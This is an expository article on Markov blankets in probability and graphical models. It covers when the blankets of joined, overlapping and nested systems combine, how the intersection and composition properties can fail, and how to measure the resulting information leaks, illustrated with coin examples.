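# Combining Markov blankets: nested and overlapping systems

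## Markov blankets and what it means to combine them

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens a system off from everything else. Anyone who knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about the system from the variables beyond it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 in his work on networks for probabilistic reasoning. For a long time it stayed in statistics and machine learning, where analysts use a blanket to decide which measurements to keep for a prediction. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues recount in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that since about 2012, neuroscientists and philosophers have also treated blankets as the boundaries of cells, organisms and societies. Most of them work within the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that a system with a Markov blanket can be described as inferring the causes of its inputs.

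Boundaries in nature usually nest or overlap. Cells make up organs, organs make up animals, and one person can belong to both a family and a firm. If each part has a Markov blanket, does the whole have one, and can we work it out from the blankets of the parts?

### Blankets and boundaries

Let X, Y and Z be disjoint subsets of a finite set V of random variables. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, when p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z) for every value z that can occur. This means that once Z is known, Y gives no further information about X.

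Now choose a system T inside V. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, call a set M of variables outside T a Markov blanket of T if

T ⊥ V \ (T ∪ M) | M,

where the backslash means "without". A Markov boundary is a blanket from which nothing can go without loss of the screening. Many authors say "blanket" when they mean the boundary, and Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, openly adopt that habit.

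The difference matters because blankets are easy to find. The set of all variables outside T is a blanket of T, since no variable remains to screen off. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) calls this the trivial blanket. Adding outside variables to any blanket gives another blanket, so we learn much about where T ends only from a small one.

### Reading a blanket from a graph

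Take nine variables, x1 to x9, in a row, with a line between each and the next. In an undirected graphical model of this kind, the joint probability is a product of factors, and each factor involves only variables with lines between them. A set M separates two groups if every path from one to the other runs through M. As Cohen and Parmentier (2019) explain in *Two generalizations of Markov blankets*, separation in the graph guarantees conditional independence in every distribution that factorises this way. The blanket is therefore the set of neighbours:

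- x5 has the blanket {x4, x6};
- the pair {x4, x5} has {x3, x6};
- the scattered system {x3, x7} has {x2, x4, x6, x8}.

In a directed graph, arrows replace the lines, and each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For the chain x1 → x2 → … → x9, the blanket of x5 is still {x4, x6}. Adding an arrow from x1 to x6 expands it to {x1, x4, x6}.

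The blanket of x5 includes x1, although no arrow connects them, because both are causes of x6. Suppose x6 records whether x5 and x1 agree. An observer who knows x6 can then work out x5 from x1. Two independent causes become informative about each other once their common effect is known. The graphical test for this, d-separation, treats a path as closed at a common effect until the observer knows that effect or something downstream of it. Knowing any other variable on the path closes the path. For a system of several variables, *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines the blanket in the same way, as the parents, children and co-parents of all the members, excluding the members themselves.

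A graph can make a blanket look larger than it needs to be, because an arrow allows dependence but does not guarantee it. If x5 in the plain chain is a coin toss that does not depend on x4, then {x6} alone is enough to screen x5 off from the rest. A graph is called faithful to a distribution when every independence in the distribution appears as a separation in the graph. Without faithfulness, the blanket read from the graph still screens off the variable, but it may not be a boundary, meaning a blanket with no unnecessary members.

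By convention, the blanket of T lies outside T, which causes trouble later. Cohen and Parmentier describe this blanket as the outer boundary. The blanket of everything outside T lies within T and forms the inner boundary. For {x4, x5, x6} on the undirected chain, the outer boundary is {x3, x7} and the inner boundary is {x4, x6}. Biologists usually count a membrane as part of the cell, so their "system" is often T together with its blanket.

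### Rules for reasoning about independence

Five rules do most of the work in arguments about combined blankets. X, Y, Z and W stand for separate sets of variables.

- Decomposition: if X ⊥ Y ∪ W | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z. Independence from a whole gives independence from each part.
- Weak union: if X ⊥ Y ∪ W | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z ∪ W. Learning one irrelevant part does not make the other part relevant.
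- Contraction: if X ⊥ W | Z and X ⊥ Y | Z ∪ W, then X ⊥ Y ∪ W | Z. If W adds nothing, and Y adds nothing after W, the two together add nothing.
- Intersection: if X ⊥ Y | Z ∪ W and X ⊥ W | Z ∪ Y, then X ⊥ Y ∪ W | Z. If each is superfluous once the other is known, both are superfluous.
- Composition: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z, then X ⊥ Y ∪ W | Z. If neither is informative alone, the pair is uninformative.

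Decomposition, weak union and contraction hold for every probability distribution. Because of weak union, a blanket remains a blanket when extra outside variables are added to it. The intersection and composition properties can fail, and *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys when they do.

The intersection property fails when variables are copies of one another. Let X, Y and W be three displays of the same coin toss. Once either Y or W is known, the other adds no information about X. The intersection property would then imply that X is independent of Y and W together, which is false. Here X has two different boundaries, {Y} and {W}. Liu and Liu call Y and W "information equivalent" with respect to X, and prove that the intersection property holds exactly when no such equivalence occurs. Where the property holds, every variable has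 a single boundary.

A distribution that gives every combination of values a positive probability has the intersection property. Boege describes a weaker condition that is also sufficient. It links a value of Y to a value of W whenever the two can occur together. If the links connect all the values into one piece, the property holds for that pair. With copied coins, heads links only to heads and tails only to tails, so the values form two separate pieces and the condition fails.

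Composition fails when variables are informative only jointly, even if all probabilities are positive. Lee and colleagues give the example of a variable that indicates, with 90 per cent reliability, whether the number of heads among three fair coins is odd. Knowing the results of one or two coins doesn't help predict this variable, but knowing all three does. An algorithm that builds a blanket by testing one coin at a time will therefore add none of them.

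Small samples can similarly hide dependence even when the true distribution is well behaved. In another of their examples, the report indicates whether exactly one of the three coins shows heads. With 100 samples, a standard algorithm, Grow and Shrink, recovered 28 per cent of the blanket variables, while a version that looks at up to four variables together recovered all of them. With 1,000 samples, the two did equally well.

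### Measuring a failure in bits

Exact independence is a demanding condition, so it helps to have a measure of how badly a proposed blanket misses it. Mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

summed over all pairs of values. Two fair coins tossed separately share 0 bits. Two fair coins that always land the same way share 1 bit. The conditional version, I(X; Y | Z), averages the same quantity over the values of Z, and it is zero exactly when X ⊥ Y | Z.

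The leak of a proposed blanket M is the information that T and the outside still share once M is known: I(T; V \ (T ∪ M) | M). Suppose T records two separate fair coins, the outside holds a copy of both, and M shows only the first. The leak is 1 bit, all of it from the second coin. If the outside copy of that second coin is wrong one time in ten, the leak drops to about 0.53 bits. The chain rule for mutual information puts the leak in context:

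I(T; V \ T) = I(T; M) + leak.

The left side does not depend on M. Any information T shares with the rest of the world is either captured by M or leaks past it, and enlarging M can never increase the leak. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses conditional mutual information similarly in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, where a membrane or national border need only be an approximate blanket.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate redundant from synergistic information that two parts carry about a target. Redundancy is information that each part carries alone. If two fair coins always match and the target is the face they show, either coin gives the full bit and the second adds nothing. Synergy is information that the parts carry only together. If the coins are independent and the target is whether they match, each coin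 alone gives 0 bits and the pair gives 1.

Write R for redundancy, S for synergy, and U₁ and U₂ for what only one part supplies. Then

I(X₁; T) = R + U₁

I(X₂; T) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

That is three equations for four unknowns. If none of the amounts can be negative, the equations settle both coin examples, but in general we also need a definition of R. Williams and Beer's definition assigns 1 bit of redundancy when the target just records two separate coins, although the coins have nothing in common. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Some of the properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible with one another.

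The difference between redundancy and synergy, R − S, does not depend on that dispute, because it equals I(X₁; T) + I(X₂; T) − I(X₁, X₂; T). Boege's results show that, for three variables, the intersection property can fail only where this difference is positive, and composition only where it is negative. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) notes that a difference of zero does not mean that both amounts are zero. Suppose A, B and C are independent fair coins, one part shows A and B, the other shows A and C, and the target records A and whether B matches C. Coin A gives 1 bit of redundancy and the match gives 1 bit of synergy, so the difference is zero.

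Synergy can also arise between two systems and their surroundings. Liu and Liu construct a network in which A and B are each independent of the pair {C, D} but jointly depend on it. Examining each system separately would therefore reveal no connection to the outside.

### Four operations on systems

Two systems can merge into their union, as when {x3} and {x4} become {x3, x4}. They can overlap, as {x3, x4, x5} and {x5, x6, x7} do at x5. One can be nested inside another, as {x5} is in {x4, x5, x6}. An observer can also coarse-grain, replacing detailed variables with fewer summaries, for instance x4, x5 and x6 with their sum.

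An obvious shortcut for each operation is to build the new blanket from the old ones using only set operations. We call the result the inherited blanket. On the undirected chain, x3 has the blanket {x2, x4} and x4 has {x3, x5}. Taking the union of these blankets and removing x3 and x4 leaves {x2, x5}, which is the correct blanket for {x3, x4}. Liu and Liu's additivity theorem gives a condition under which this method always works for unions.

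### What "no blanket" can mean

The trivial blanket always exists, so the claim that a combined system has no blanket is literally false. People who make this claim may mean any of four things.

They may mean that the inherited blanket fails, even when the pair has another blanket. Suppose coins A, B and C always show the same face, and D is a separate toss. Then {B} is a blanket of A, and {A} is a blanket of B. Pooling these and removing A and B leaves the pair with an empty inherited blanket, which leaks 1 bit to C. But {C} is a blanket of the pair, and it is smaller than the trivial blanket, {C, D}.

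A stronger claim is that only the trivial blanket, which contains every other variable, is left. This is true of the noisy report on three coins if the system has only those four variables. The report still depends on any coin left out of the blanket, so the blanket must include all three. The trivial blanket also appears in the literature simply as a "Markov blanket". Bruineberg and colleagues quote early work by Friston that sorts a model's variables into a few subsets and takes the blanket of one subset to be all the others.

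A possible objection after coarse-graining is that no blanket exists among the coarse variables. Suppose x5 records two independent fair coin flips, and x4 and x6 are both copies of x5. In full detail, x5 screens x4 from x6. But if x5 is summarised by its first flip alone, x4 and x6 still share 1 bit given the summary, because both also record the second flip. If x6 has to count as outside, the summary is the only candidate left for x4's blanket, and it does not screen x4 from x6.

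Finally, a blanket may not split into inputs and outputs. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston and co-authors, 2022) divides a blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence, and active states, which the outside does not influence. Screening alone does not provide this division. In the undirected chain, {x4, x6} screens x5, but the lines have no direction, so neither variable is an input or an output. In the directed chain with the extra arrow, x4 looks like an input to x5 and x6 like an output, but x1 is only a co-parent of x5, neither its parent nor its child. Bruineberg and colleagues find that authors disagree about co-parents: some count them as active states, some sort them by whether the outside influences them, and others leave them out.

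These findings have different implications for anyone who treats blankets as the boundaries of cells, organisms and groups. If the inherited blanket fails, a tissue's boundary is not simply what remains of its cells' boundaries. A failure among coarse variables may instead result from the chosen description. If only the trivial blanket is left, the tissue's only boundary is the rest of the world. If the blanket does not split into sensory and active states, the tissue may have a boundary but nothing we could call senses or actions.

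## Joining two systems

Neighbouring systems usually appear in each other's blankets. While we treat them as separate, each can help screen the other from the rest of the world. Once we join them, both lie inside the new boundary, so only variables outside it can screen the joined system from everything else.

Liu and Liu give a condition under which this costs nothing. Let T1 and T2 be disjoint systems with blankets M1 and M2. The inherited blanket of the pair is

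N = (M1 ∪ M2) \ (T1 ∪ T2).

The additivity theorem states that N is a blanket of T1 ∪ T2 if the joined system has the local intersection property. This property requires that no two separate parts of the joined system are equivalent sources of information about any outside variables, and that no two separate sets of outside variables are equivalent sources of information about the joined system. Both conditions must hold whichever other outside variables are already known. The property is weaker than the full intersection property because it allows duplicates elsewhere in the world.

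### The proof, a chain and a medical network

Here R denotes the variables outside T1, T2 and N, not redundancy as in the previous section. The proof has three steps.

1. Since M1 is a blanket of T1, it screens T1 from everything else. Everything else consists of R and whatever members of N and T2 are not already in M1. Weak union lets us move those members into the condition, which gives T1 ⊥ R | N ∪ T2.
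2. The same argument for T2 gives T2 ⊥ R | N ∪ T1.
3. So T1 adds nothing about R once we know T2, and T2 adds nothing once we know T1. Intersection then gives T1 ∪ T2 ⊥ R | N, which means that N is a blanket of the pair.

Only the third step needs an assumption, and the first half of the local property, which concerns parts of the joined system, is enough. The second half guarantees that the joined system has a single boundary. Assuming both halves, Liu and Liu show that additivity also holds for boundaries, meaning that if M1 and M2 are the unique boundaries of T1 and T2, then N is the unique boundary of the pair. *A hybrid algorithm for Bayesian network structure learning* (2015) contains an earlier proof of additivity for boundaries, in work on predicting several labels at once.

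On the undirected chain of nine variables, let T1 = {x3, x4} and T2 = {x5, x6}. Their blankets are {x2, x5} and {x4, x7}, so N = {x2, x7} and R = {x1, x8, x9}. In step 1, x2 and x5 screen {x3, x4} from the other five variables, so moving x6 and x7 into the condition gives {x3, x4} ⊥ {x1, x8, x9} | {x2, x5, x6, x7}. Step 2 gives {x5, x6} ⊥ {x1, x8, x9} | {x2, x3, x4, x7}. Step 3 combines the two statements and removes the four inner variables from the conditions, which gives {x3, x4, x5, x6} ⊥ {x1, x8, x9} | {x2, x7}.

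Liu and Liu also apply the theorem to ALARM, a standard test network with 37 variables and 46 arrows that models the monitoring of hospital patients. Variable X22 has the blanket {X1, X4, X15, X21, X23, X27, X29}, and X23 has {X2, X22, X24, X25, X27, X29}. Pooling the two sets and removing X22 and X23, which are in each other's blankets, leaves nine variables: X1, X2, X4, X15, X21, X24, X25, X27 and X29. Once these are known, the other 26 add nothing about the pair, so a patient record that lacks X32 to X37, for example, is as good as a complete one for predicting X22 and X23. Adding X21 as a third target, with the blanket {X15, X19, X20, X22, X29}, brings in X19 and X20 and removes X21 itself, for a total of ten.

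Liu and Liu found in their experiments that the usual statistical tests become unreliable for a group of five or six targets, because the group has so many combinations of values. Using the theorem to build the joint blanket from the blankets of single targets avoids many of these tests and also saves effort.

We need no assumption when M2 contains no member of T1, even if M1 contains members of T2. M2 then lies inside N, so N alone screens T2 from R. Step 1 still holds, and contraction, which is valid in every distribution, combines the two statements. On the chain, x2 and x6 have the blankets {x1, x3} and {x5, x7}. Neither blanket contains the other system, so {x1, x3, x5, x7} is a blanket for the pair whatever the probabilities. The assumption matters only when each blanket contains part of the other system, which is normal for two systems that interact directly.

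### Systems that shield each other

The three matching coins from the previous section are the simplest example of failure. A and B shield each other from C, so the inherited blanket of {A, B} is empty and leaks 1 bit. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof hold, but step 3 fails because A and B are information equivalent with respect to C.

The two systems need not be copies of each other. Liu and Liu's Example 1 has four variables and the arrows A → B, A → C and C → D.

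- A is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.
- If A = 1, B is 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. If A = 2, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If A = 3, B is always 3.
- C is 1 whenever A is 1 or 2. If A = 3, C is 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1.
- D copies C when C is 1 or 2. If C = 3, D is 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3.

Someone who sees B = 1 cannot tell whether A is 1 or 2. But C depends only on whether A is 3, and knowing B is enough to determine that. So {B} is a blanket of A, {A} is a blanket of B, and the inherited blanket of the pair is again empty.

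The leak is I(A, B; C, D), which the chain rule splits into I(A, B; C) + I(A, B; D | C). The second term is zero because D depends on A and B only through C. The first term reduces to I(A; C) because B gives no information about C beyond what A gives. This equals H(C) − H(C | A), where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. With the values from the tables, the leak is 1.159 − 0.188 = 0.971 bits. The same result follows more directly from the fact that A and C both reveal whether A is 3 and share no other information. The entropy of a yes-or-no question with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.971 bits.

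That shorter route works in general. Boege describes a result that information theorists call the double Markov property. If each of two variables screens the other from a third, then the third depends on the pair only through their shared part, the information that either variable alone determines. In Example 1, the shared part is the answer to "is A equal to 3?". With exact blankets, the leak is at most the entropy of this shared part given N. Boege's analysis shows that if all the variables have just two values, the failure can occur only if the two systems determine each other completely. With three values, as in Example 1, one shared distinction is enough.

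Continuous variables can share a distinction too. In an example from *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014), A lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, B equals A plus noise of at most 0.3, and X is near 10 if B is positive and near 0 if it is negative. A and B almost never have the same value, but they always have the same sign, so each screens the other from X. Both signs are equally likely, so the pair shares 1 bit with X. Peters proves that, for continuous densities, two variables can screen each other from X while still sharing information with it exactly when the region of possible pairs (A, B) falls into pieces that no sequence of horizontal and vertical moves can connect.

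The trouble can occur even when each part has only one boundary. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) shows that adding noise to every variable outside one of a target's boundaries makes that boundary the only one. In the three-coin example, if noise makes C show the wrong face one time in a hundred while A and B still match exactly, {B} is the only boundary of A, and {A} is the only boundary of B. The inherited blanket is still empty, and it leaks 0.92 bits.

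Whether two blankets combine correctly depends on how the analyst chose them. In the graph of Example 1, the children of A are B and C, so the graph gives {B, C} as the blanket of A and {A] as the blanket of B. Pooling these and removing A and B gives {C}, which is correct. Blankets read from a correct graph always combine properly, whatever the probabilities, because the parents, children and co-parents of a group are those of its members, minus the members themselves. The failure occurs when the analyst notices that B alone is enough for A and drops C from A's blanket. C is superfluous for A only as long as B counts as outside the system. An analyst who plans to join systems later should therefore hesitate before trimming their blankets.

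Algorithms that learn blankets from data do this trimming automatically. In *Multi-Target Markov Boundary Discovery*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues show how a variable can get lost as a result. A search for the boundary of T1 may select T2 first and then reject Z because Z adds no further information. A search for the boundary of T2 may likewise select T1 first and reject Z, so both results omit Z even though it is informative about both targets. Whenever one target appears in the other's boundary, their algorithm checks for such cases and restores the lost variables. The problem is relevant in practice. Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, describe data with several boundaries for one target as common in applications, and such data always contain information equivalence.

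### Repairing the inherited blanket

When N fails, Liu and Liu add a set S of outside variables so that N ∪ S is a blanket of the pair. They call S a Markov blanket supplementary. If nothing can go from S without spoiling the result, it is a Markov boundary supplementary. They prove that three other descriptions pick out exactly the same supplements:

- S makes the remaining dependence between the two systems, I(T1; T2 | N ∪ S), as small as any choice of outside variables can make it;
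- S carries as much information about the pair, beyond what N carries, as any set of outside variables can;
- N ∪ S is a blanket of T1 in a world from which we have deleted T2, or the other way round.

The first description may seem odd, because a boundary concerns the inside and the outside, while I(T1; T2 | N ∪ S) concerns two things that are both inside. The explanation is an equation in their proof. If M1 and M2 are exact blankets, then

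leak of N ∪ S = I(T1; T2 | N ∪ S) − I(T1; T2 | all outside variables).

Some of the dependence between the two systems is private, meaning that it remains even when we know everything outside. The rest comes through information that is also present outside, and the leak is the amount of it that N ∪ S does not capture. The probability tables of Example 1 give the following values, in bits.

| Supplement S | Leak to the rest | I(A; B \| S) |
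|---|---|---|
| none | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| {D} | 0.165 | 0.240 |
| {C} | 0 | 0.075 |
| {C, D} | 0 | 0.075 |

The two columns differ by 0.075 bits in every row. This difference is the private part, which arises because B tends towards different values depending on whether A is 1 or 2. C is a complete repair with or without D, but D alone is a poor one because it sometimes gives the wrong value of C.

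The third description leads to an algorithm, Liu and Liu's IAMBS. It starts with N and uses only one of the systems, say T2. The growing phase repeatedly adds the outside variable most strongly associated with T2 given the current set, and stops when no outside variable still depends on T2 given that set. The shrinking phase removes any members of S that have become unnecessary, then does the same for N. In Example 1, with T2 = {B}, the algorithm compares I(B; C) = 0.971 with I(B; D) = 0.806 and adds C. B and D are independent given C, so it stops with the correct boundary, {C}.

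The final check on N is necessary because an inherited blanket can also be too large. Suppose A, B and C are copies of one variable, D, E and F are copies of another, and a seventh variable G depends on C and F. One blanket of {C, F} is {B, E}, and one blanket of {G} is {B, D}. The inherited blanket is {B, D, E}. It screens the joined system, but D and E are always equal, so {B, E} would be enough.

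For more than two targets, the procedure joins them one at a time. Liu and Liu tested it on six artificial networks of 200 to 801 variables, with two to eight targets and samples of 500 or 5,000. It was generally more accurate and faster than algorithms that treat all the targets as one large variable.

### Dependence that appears only jointly

Treating the targets as one variable has a further weakness. Most search algorithms test outside variables one at a time, which is bound to fail in Liu and Liu's synergy network from the previous section, where the pair {A, B} depends on C and D together but on neither alone. A search that starts with an empty set tests C and D separately, finds no dependence on either, and stops.

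Four coins show the same pattern in a simpler form. Three fair coins, A, B and C, are tossed separately, and D is set so that the number of heads is even. Any three of the four coins are independent. But A and B match exactly when C and D match, so the two pairs share 1 bit of information. If a search for the Markov blanket of {A, B} tests C and D separately, it will return the empty set and miss that bit.

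Additivity holds in the four-coin example. The only blanket of A is {B, C, D}, the only blanket of B is {A, C, D}, and the inherited blanket {C, D} is correct. The search fails because composition fails. Liu and Liu prove their stepwise algorithm correct provided that each single target satisfies a local form of composition. This condition is weaker than requiring the same of all the targets together, and it covers cases in which synergy arises only between the joined system and the outside. It does not help with the four coins, because B is independent of each other coin taken alone and a search for its blanket also comes back empty.

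One remedy is to score whole sets of variables. Wu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Practical Markov Boundary Learning without Strong Assumptions*, map the variables into a space where such joint effects become linear, then look for the set that predicts the target as well as all the variables do. Checking every possible set is infeasible when there are many variables, so their algorithm first ranks the candidates and then searches a reduced problem.

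### Systems that almost shield each other

Real measurements contain noise, which usually makes every combination of values possible. The intersection property then holds, and therefore so does the additivity theorem, but noise protects against failures of the theorem much less than this suggests.

Let A, B and C be readings of one hidden fair coin, each wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others. All eight combinations can occur. The three readings agree with probability 0.9703, and each of the other six combinations has probability 0.00495. By symmetry, I(A; C | B) = I(B; C | A) = 0.041 bits, so {B} is very nearly a blanket of A, and {A} of B. Joining A and B on that basis gives an empty blanket, but the joined system still shares I(A, B; C) = 0.900 bits with C.

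The theorem holds here. The exact blanket of A is {B, C}, that of B is {A, C}, and the inherited blanket {C} is right. The error comes from rounding 0.041 down to zero, which an analyst with limited data may well do. Liu and Liu, in one version of their tests for samples of 500, tried a threshold of 0.05 for a single target and treated anything smaller as independence. Cleaner readings make the problem worse, as the next table shows (again in bits).

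| Chance that a reading is wrong | Leak of each single blanket | Leak of the joint blanket | Joint leak ÷ sum of single leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.411 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.900 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.0074 | 0.987 | 67 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no finite value |

The reason becomes clear if we split the joint leak into parts. The calculation below follows from the definitions alone and is not a published theorem. By the chain rule,

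I(T1, T2; R | N) = I(T1; R | N) + I(T2; R | N, T1).

Now look at the first term on the right. Learning T2 changes what T1 tells us about R from I(T1; R | N) to I(T1; R | N, T2). The difference between these two amounts is the net redundancy of T1 and T2 about R given N, that is, redundancy minus synergy. Substituting it gives

I(T1, T2; R | N) = I(T1; R | N, T2) + I(T2; R | N, T1) + net redundancy.

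The first two terms are small whenever the single blankets are good. N and T2 together include all of M1, so by weak union the first term cannot exceed the leak of M1. In the same way, the second term cannot exceed the leak of M2. The third term has no such limit. It measures the information about the outside that T1 and T2 share, and tests of the single blankets cannot detect it because each test holds the other system fixed. For the noisy coins, the three terms are 0.0407 + 0.0407 + 0.8190 = 0.9004. With exact blankets, the first two terms are zero and the leak is entirely net redundancy, as in Example 1.

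Synergy has the opposite effect, making the joint leak smaller than the sum of the first two terms. Suppose T1 and T2 are independent fair coin flips, N is empty, and R records whether they match. Each of the first two terms is 1 bit and the net redundancy is −1 bit, so the joint leak is 1 bit.

We can still put a ceiling on the third term. Net redundancy is symmetrical in its three arguments, so it also equals I(T1; T2 | N) − I(T1; T2 | N, R), and it cannot exceed I(T1; T2 | N). Hence

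joint leak ≤ leak of M1 + leak of M2 + I(T1; T2 | N).

This holds for every distribution. Two systems that share little information once we know N are safe to join, even if their own blankets are slightly imperfect, but tightly coupled systems have no such guarantee. For the noisy coins, the upper bound is 0.94 bits, close to the actual value of 0.90.

The upper bound can be loose, because two systems may share a lot of information that is unrelated to the outside. In the exact case, the double Markov property gave a tighter bound, the entropy of what can be determined from either system alone. That bound does not hold when there is noise. No fact about the hidden coin follows with certainty from A alone and also from B alone, so the strictly shared part is zero, but the leak is 0.90 bits. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) poses a related open question about algorithmic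 information, which measures dependence by the lengths of computer programs. The question is whether some suitable notion of common information could replace mutual information in a bound of this form.

The joint leak cannot be bounded using the two single leaks alone. Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, proves that for any finite factor, some strictly positive distribution has a joint leak greater than that factor times the sum of the single leaks. The proof uses three binary variables that nearly always agree, with the same small probability for every other pattern. The noisy coins are an example of this construction. Kenig also points out that weak union and contraction, unlike intersection, hold as statements about amounts of information. When one system does not overlap the other's blanket, the proof for the joined system needs only these two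 rules, so the joint leak is at most the sum of the single leaks.

The same contrast appears when an analyst learns a graph from data and then reads blankets from it. A common way to build an undirected graph is to leave out the line between two variables if they are independent given all the others. For the noisy coins, each of the three pairs has a conditional dependence of 0.041 bits. If the analyst treats this as zero, all three lines disappear, and the graph implies that the coins are independent, although any two of them share 0.86 bits. To build a directed graph, the analyst puts the variables in order and checks each one against the earlier variables that are not its parents. Kenig proves that any independence read from such a graph by d-separation is wrong by no more than the sum of the errors in those checks. With the order A, B, C and the arrows A → B → C, the only approximation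 is leaving out the arrow from A to C, which introduces an error of 0.041 bits. The blankets read from this graph are {B} for A and {A, C} for B, and joining the two systems gives the correct blanket, {C}.

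## Shared parts and systems inside systems

Suppose two systems T1 and T2 overlap. Let K be the set of variables they share, and let M1 and M2 be their blankets. M1 shields K from the world outside T1 but not from the rest of T1, which also counts as outside when we consider K alone.

### What shields the common part

Adding the rest of the system to its blanket is always enough. Whatever the probabilities, both of these sets are blankets of K:

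B1 = M1 ∪ (T1 \ T2)

B2 = M2 ∪ (T2 \ T1).

Given M1, all of T1 is independent of everything further out, so by weak union we can move T1's unshared variables into the conditioning set. The same step works for B2.

Both sets are usually too large. An obvious way to shrink them is to keep only the variables they have in common:

B1 ∩ B2 = (M1 ∩ M2) ∪ (M1 ∩ T2) ∪ (M2 ∩ T1).

These are the outside variables that appear in both blankets, plus the members of each system that appear in the other's blanket. If the intersection property holds, they form a blanket of K. In the proof, B is B1 ∩ B2, D1 is the set of variables only in B1, D2 is the set of variables only in B2, and R is the set of all variables outside K, B1 and B2.

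1. B1 is a blanket of K, so K ⊥ D2 ∪ R | B ∪ D1. By decomposition, K ⊥ D2 | B ∪ D1.
2. B2 is a blanket of K, so in the same way K ⊥ D1 | B ∪ D2.
3. The intersection property combines these into K ⊥ D1 ∪ D2 | B.
4. Weak union, applied to the first statement in step 1, gives K ⊥ R | B ∪ D1 ∪ D2. Contraction then gives K ⊥ D1 ∪ D2 ∪ R | B.

*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (2021) proves the general result these steps rely on. Under the intersection property, the overlap of two blankets of the same target is also a blanket, and the target's blankets are exactly the sets that contain its boundary. The formula for overlapping systems follows from this result and weak union, and is not taken from a published theorem.

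In the undirected chain of nine variables, let T1 = {x2, x3, x4} and T2 = {x4, x5, x6}. Their blankets are {x1, x5} and {x3, x7}. The blankets have no variables in common, but x5 belongs to T2 and x3 belongs to T1, so the formula gives {x3, x5}, which is the correct boundary of x4.

The result isn't always a boundary. If T1 = {x4, x8} and T2 = {x4, x9}, the formula gives {x3, x5, x8, x9}. It includes x8 and x9 because they are neighbours of each other, although neither is needed to shield x4.

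### When the formula fails

Let X, P and Q be copies of one coin toss, and let U and W be separate tosses of two other coins. The system {X, U} has the blanket {P}, and {X, W} has the blanket {Q}. The two blankets share no member and neither contains part of the other system, so the formula gives the common part, X, an empty blanket. This leaks 1 bit, because P and Q both show the same face as X. The sets {P, U} and {Q, W} are still blankets for X, as they must be. The formula fails only at the step of taking their overlap, because P and Q are interchangeable and each set contains a different one.

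The size of the error follows from the chain rule:

leak of B = leak of B1 + I(K; D1 | B).

The first term is at most the leak of M1. The second is the information about K that we lose by discarding D1. With the noisy coins from the previous section as X, P and Q, {P} and {Q} leak only 0.04 bits each, but the formula's empty blanket leaks 0.04 + 0.86 = 0.90 bits. A further application of the chain rule gives a ceiling:

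leak of B ≤ leak of M1 + leak of M2 + I(D1; D2 | B).

Trimming is therefore safe if the two discarded sets share little information once we know B.

For exact blankets, we can apply Boege's test of linked values to D1 and D2 at each value of B. The test doesn't involve K, so if the values always form one piece, the formula is correct for any common part. D1 and D2 can fail the test even when the formula is correct, for instance when both record a coin flip unrelated to K.

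Blankets read from a correct graph don't have this problem. Cohen and Parmentier prove that a set of outside variables separates a system from the rest of a graph exactly when it contains the system's graphical blanket. The overlap of two separating sets also contains that blanket, so it separates the system too. If arrows run from X to P and from X to Q, the graph gives both systems the blanket {P, Q}, and the formula returns {P, Q} for X.

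The same failure can be common outside probability theory. Machine learning models represent words and images as vectors called embeddings. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) treats two vectors as independent given a set of others if they are at right angles after we subtract everything the set can reproduce. Suppose a, b, c and d are vectors in a plane, no two of them parallel. Any two of b, c and d can reproduce a completely, so {b, c} and {c, d} are both blankets of a. Their overlap {c} is not a blanket, because after we subtract what c can reproduce, the remainders of a and b lie along the same line, not at right angles. Embeddings usually have far more vectors than dimensions, and the paper finds that the intersection property rarely holds for them.

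### Systems inside systems

Suppose a system S lies inside a larger system T with blanket M. By weak union, M ∪ (T \ S) is a blanket of S in every distribution. Under the intersection property, every blanket of S contains its boundary. The boundary of the inner system must therefore lie within the outer system and its blanket:

boundary of S ⊆ (T \ S) ∪ M.

A cell's boundary can include only other parts of the animal and parts of the animal's own boundary. On the chain, the set T = {x4, x5, x6} has the boundary {x3, x7}. The boundary of x5 is {x4, x6}, which lies entirely inside T. The boundary of x4 is {x3, x5}, which includes x3 from T's boundary.

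By the additivity theorem, each variable in the boundary of T also belongs to the boundary of at least one of T's parts. The same is true at every level of a hierarchy, however deep, provided the intersection property holds.

The first step of this argument also works for imperfect blankets. If M leaks a little, M ∪ (T \ S) leaks no more than M does, because weak union also holds for amounts of information. By contrast, joining two systems can turn two small leaks into a large one.

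The guarantee can fail when some variables are copies of others. Suppose A, B, C and D always show the same face, and let T = {A, B}, with the boundary {C}. Then {D} is a valid boundary of the inner system {A}, although D lies outside both T and the chosen boundary of T.

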